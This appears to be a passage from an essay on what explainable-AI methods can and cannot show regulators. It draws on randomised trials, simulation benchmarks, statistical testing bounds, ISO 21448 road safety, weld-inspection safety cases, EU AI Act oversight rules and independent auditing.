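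Someone who knows the rule can also work out whose decisions a change to it would affect. If the bank raised the weight on savings from 5 to 6, the applicant's score would be 75,000 + 150,000 = 225,000, and the bank would approve the loan. The bank could list all such applicants before changing anything, although it could get the same list by running the new rule on old applications. Neither method would show how many of them will repay.

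To predict effects outside the model, someone has to observe what people do, ideally in a trial that assigns the system at random. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) shows how wrong people's predictions can be without such a trial. Researchers at the evaluation organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer, and even afterwards the programmers believed AI had reduced the time by 20%.

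To find out why, the researchers labelled 143 hours of the programmers' screen recordings and collected interviews and surveys. They found evidence that five of 21 possible factors had contributed to the slowdown. An explanation of how the AI wrote a piece of code would have left out most of what they were looking for, such as how having the AI available changed the way programmers spent their time.

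However, trials go out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and estimated that AI now reduced the time by 18% for programmers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR considers this weak evidence and thinks the true saving is probably larger. The spread of AI tools had made their effect harder to measure, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

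Simulation avoids this problem, because researchers can replay the same events with and without a change. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, built simulated call centres for 14 fictional banks and asked ten language models to forecast the effects of changes such as adding an AI voice agent. On average, every model predicted the direction of each effect correctly, but all of them overestimated the size of the same three:

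| Change and effect | Forecasts | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI voice agent: rise in repeat calls | 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points | 0.10 percentage points |
| Offering to call people back: shorter wait | 1.1 to 5.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| AI assistance for staff: shorter calls | 9.0 to 12.6 seconds | 8.6 seconds |

The simulated effects may not match those of real voice agents. The simulator uses call records from 1999, and Siddiqui and Perera had to assume how AI would change the calls, drawing on surveys and earlier studies where they could. As a partial check, they asked language models to forecast the results of 33 real changes at organisations. The models that did best on the simulated banks also tended to do best on the real changes (a rank correlation of 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92). This supports the ranking of the models but doesn't show that the simulated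 effects are the right size. Siddiqui works for a start-up that publishes the benchmark.

The forecasters had staff rosters, call volumes and costs, but no account of how the voice agent worked internally. Neither this study nor the METR trial tested whether such an account would have improved the forecasts. Siddiqui and Perera mention a real case in which knowledge of the call centre seems to have mattered more than knowledge of the agent's internals. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot would replace 45 jobs. The staff union reported that calls were rising, and in August the bank reversed the decision.

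Some effects become visible only once a system is in use and someone looks at many cases together. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't recognised this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time, and an explanation attached to each alert would also have covered only one patient.

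Other effects build up over time. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in everyday use, gives the example of people who develop psychological problems after relying heavily on chatbots. No single reply causes the harm, so explaining replies one by one would not reveal it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends studying such effects through field tests and data on how people use AI, but warns that the effects are too diffuse to assess with high confidence.

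## What explanations can assure a regulator

A regulator often has to approve or reject a system before anyone can observe its effects. Reed and colleagues suggest that explanations could help. If a system seems to make decisions much as people do, a regulator might take this as "adequate assurance" that the system will probably do no more harm than a person would in situations nobody has tested. They also suggest that the law might require developers of some types of AI to use XAI tools. They don't want regulators to require a full account of a system's reasoning, because few developers could provide one, so the requirement would often amount to a ban.

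### From human-like reasoning to safe behaviour

The assurance argument depends on four claims:

1. The explanation accurately describes how the system decides.
2. The system, so described, decides much as people do.
3. A system that decides like a person in familiar situations will also do so in unfamiliar ones.
4. People decide well enough in unfamiliar situations to serve as the standard.

Researchers have sometimes judged an explanation's accuracy by how human-like it looks, which makes the argument circular. *ExSum* (2022) mentions a study whose researchers considered their explanations correct because the word "hate" contributed most to many negative ratings. If a model relies on a shortcut, a correct explanation should look wrong to people. A developer who chooses the explanation method with the most sensible-looking results may therefore hide the shortcuts that a regulator needs to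 see.

Whether an explanation looks human-like is also subjective. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed how researchers use heat maps to explain game-playing agents and found interpretations that no experiment could clearly disprove. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The paper warns that researchers' expectations strongly influence what they see in the maps, and a regulator looking for human-like reasoning would start with such an expectation.

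The weakest step is from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (2023) tested an image classifier on wildlife photographs from a location it had not been trained on. The heat maps highlighted too much of the background, such as branches and the ground. Sensible heat maps from familiar locations are therefore weak evidence of what a model will rely on in a new one. It may switch to a shortcut there, as some models in the bracket experiment did.

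Some evidence links human-like explanations to better behaviour on unusual inputs. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that networks that resist adversarial changes tend to have clearer heat maps, in which people can recognise the shapes in the picture. But resisting tiny alterations to a familiar picture is very different from handling an animal the network has never seen. The finding also doesn't show that every network with clear heat maps is robust.

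Human decisions are a debatable standard too. In a 2016 crash, a Tesla's software apparently mistook another vehicle for part of the sky, which no human driver would do. Yet according to Reed and colleagues, Teslas driving themselves had far fewer accidents before then than human drivers would have had. A regulator who insisted on human-like reasoning might have kept a safer system off the road.

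Regulators let people drive after a short test that includes few strange situations. Reed and colleagues point out that people have an intuitive sense of how reliable other people are, but can't judge an AI system the same way. An examiner can assume that a learner who stops for a dog would also stop for a peacock, because the learner has years of experience with animals from everyday life. A human-like heat map doesn't show that an AI system has any such experience.

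Reasoning can also look human because it repeats a human mistake. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss a university that uses test scores to predict how well applicants will do. Better schools may improve both test scores and later performance. If the model has no information about schools, its weight on test scores will be

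weight = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(score, school quality) / Var(score)

Here β₁ and β₂ are the weights that test scores and school quality would have if the model used both. With invented values of 0.5 for β₁, 2 for β₂ and 0.1 for the ratio, the model's weight on test scores is 0.7, of which 0.2 comes from school quality. An explanation would correctly show the 0.7, and an admissions officer would probably find that reasonable. But if the university treats a low score as a sign that someone can't learn, it penalises applicants for having gone to a bad school.

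Mukundan and colleagues argue that even a completely transparent model can leave this kind of question unanswered. For example, 1,000 recorded cases of a disease could mean that doctors detected 10% of 10,000 infections or half of 2,000. Someone has to measure the detection rate to find out which is right, because neither more case counts of the same kind nor an explanation of how a model processes them can show it.

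Explanations are more useful for interpreting a test than for replacing it. Reed and colleagues suggest using XAI to check that a system avoided a failure because it recognised the danger rather than by luck. If a car stops for a pedestrian but the heat map highlights a parked van behind the pedestrian, the tester can move the van and repeat the test.

### What a run of successful tests shows

Testing can support a claim about untested situations without any explanation, as long as the testers choose the tests at random. Suppose a system fails in a share p of the situations it meets. The chance that it passes n random tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

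p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all 3,000 of its tests, a regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, the system would pass every test less than 5% of the time. This holds only if the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use, the testers notice every failure, and nobody changes the system afterwards.

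The bound is weak when failures are rare and serious. To show that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, testers would need about 300 million miles without a death. A car that fails every time it meets a peacock, which happens on one trip in 10,000, has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 random trips without a failure.

Explanations can help testers find such failures sooner. Suppose that 2% of a car's camera images contain glare, and that its detector fails on 10% of those and on no others, for an overall failure rate of 0.2%. If an explanation leads testers to suspect glare, they can test 30 images with glare and have a 96% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 6% for 30 random images.

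But tests chosen this way don't support the 3/n bound. If the explanation had pointed to snow, the testers might have run 3,000 tests on snowy images without glare and found no failures. The formula would then give a limit of 0.1%, half the true rate. Finding failures doesn't give the overall rate either, since three failures in 30 images with glare don't mean the detector fails on 10% of all images.

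If testers know how common glare is, they can combine the two approaches by using the explanation to identify the group and then choosing images at random within it. If the developer fixes the detector and it passes on 300 new random images with glare, its failure rate on such images is below about 1%. Glare occurs in 2% of images, so these failures add at most about 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The developer would also need to test new random images without glare, because the fix may have caused failures there.

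### Known and unknown hazards on the road

The standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. Its examples of causes include failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and unexpected behaviour by a decision-making algorithm. ISO considers these causes particularly relevant to machine learning.

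The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how developers reduce the number of hazardous scenarios by identifying unknown hazards and mitigating known ones. Volvo's trouble with hopping kangaroos was an unknown hazard until someone noticed it. XAI fits into this process wherever it can reveal such hazards earlier.

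Some unknown hazards will always remain. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and to show through statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) adds that the test scenarios have to represent all the conditions the car is designed for, as well as foreseeable misuse. (SOTIF is short for "safety of the intended functionality".) Scenarios that testers picked because of an explanation would not meet that requirement by themselves.

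The standard leaves much of the detail to developers. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) explains that they must set numerical acceptance criteria for each safety goal. They can choose from 16 suggested methods of evaluating the remaining risk. The standard's 2022 edition also added a clause on what to do once cars are in use, including watching for new hazards.

### Explanations in a safety case

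Engineers usually present evidence of this kind in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how the developer breaks the main claim into smaller and smaller claims until evidence supports each one. Claims about failure rates have mostly relied on statistical testing, according to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022).

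Some researchers want explanations to play a larger part in assurance. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes using heat maps, LIME and integrated gradients as evidence in safety cases for British health software. *Explainable AI* (2026) suggests certifying engineering models partly by checking their explanations against physical laws, such as conservation of energy. Physical laws are a better standard for engineering than resemblance to human reasoning, because they also apply in situations that no engineer has met.

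The weld inspection example from Di Francesco and colleagues shows what explanations and tests each contribute. They compared three ways to inspect radiographs: a human inspector, whom they assumed to be perfect, the model alone, and a hybrid. In the hybrid, a human checks any weld that the model labels as cracked or as lacking penetration, meaning that the weld metal doesn't go deep enough. These are the expected costs of inspection, repairs and missed flaws per radiograph:

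| True state of the weld | Human | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, while the human is cheapest for flawed ones. If the three kinds of flaw are equally common, the hybrid is the best choice overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

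The figures for lack of penetration show how cautious the analysis is. The model correctly classified all 60 test radiographs with this flaw, but by the 3/n rule it could still get up to 5% of such radiographs wrong. Di Francesco and colleagues used a Bayesian method that starts as if each of the four possible answers had already come up once, so the estimated chance that the model calls such a weld sound is 1 in 64. Missing the flaw costs about £97,500 on average, so this chance adds about £1,520 to the expected cost, enough to make the model more expensive than the human inspector.

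None of these figures depends on an explanation. The researchers also made heat maps for a weld that lacked penetration, and the maps highlighted the dark line where metal was missing. The researchers treat this as evidence that the model decides in a valid way. That seems fair for this weld, but the maps don't change the estimate of 1 in 64. They also give no information about the nine flawed welds that the model classified as sound, seven of which had porosity.

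An explanation could still improve the safety case by suggesting further tests. A counterfactual search changed the model's answer for one weld from "lack of penetration" to "no anomaly" by altering pixels around the dark line. An inspector could then collect real radiographs with faint lines, and the results would affect the estimated error rates and therefore the costs. According to the analysis, such tests would be worth at most £5,107 for 100 radiographs of welds that lack penetration, even if they gave perfect knowledge of the model's reliability.

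### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's current rules on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it, including by "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
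- stay aware that they may rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, for example with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- ignore or reverse the output, or stop the system.

This is close to part of the 2021 proposal, but Article 14 doesn't require XAI. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. Its duty to detect unexpected performance applies while a system is running, so a provider might meet it with a runtime monitor that doesn't provide explanations. The warning about over-reliance also applies to explanations, since people who could see how a pricing model worked did less to correct its worst mistakes.

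These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by listed EU product safety laws, such as those for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

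The duties will apply to systems in use before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European standard on human oversight was still a draft in the autumn of 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of its public consultation.

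### Requiring results and checking them independently

Reed and colleagues' idea of requiring XAI goes further than Article 14. But a developer could comply by producing heat maps that nobody uses. In some tests of language models, black-box tools have also found more hidden behaviours than tools that examine a model's internals, so a rule that named XAI could steer developers towards weaker methods. A more useful rule would require developers to report which failures they looked for, which they found by any method, and how the system did on random tests afterwards.

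Developers can also make deliberately misleading explanations, so explanations need independent checks. An auditor with access to the system can regenerate them, try the edits they suggest and run random tests that the developer has never seen. Di Francesco and colleagues recommend independent evaluation by safety auditors, and point out that British banks must already have their models independently validated. That rule followed the 2008 financial crisis. An official review after the crisis found that mathematical sophistication had ended up "providing false assurance".

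The 2026 EU regulation makes some of this possible. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access and explanations, and can appoint independent experts and auditors to help it. Companies can face fines for answering its requests with misleading information.

Mukundan and colleagues also want auditors to check the conclusions an organisation draws from a system's output. They propose a "Validity Case", in which the organisation states each claim it bases decisions on, with the evidence for it and the limits of its use. Suppose an employer's model accurately predicts how long applicants will stay in a job, and the employer rejects those with short predicted stays because it concludes that they lack diligence. An auditor could accept the prediction but reject the claim about diligence. The employer would then have to justify its decisions by expected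 length of stay alone, or reconsider them.
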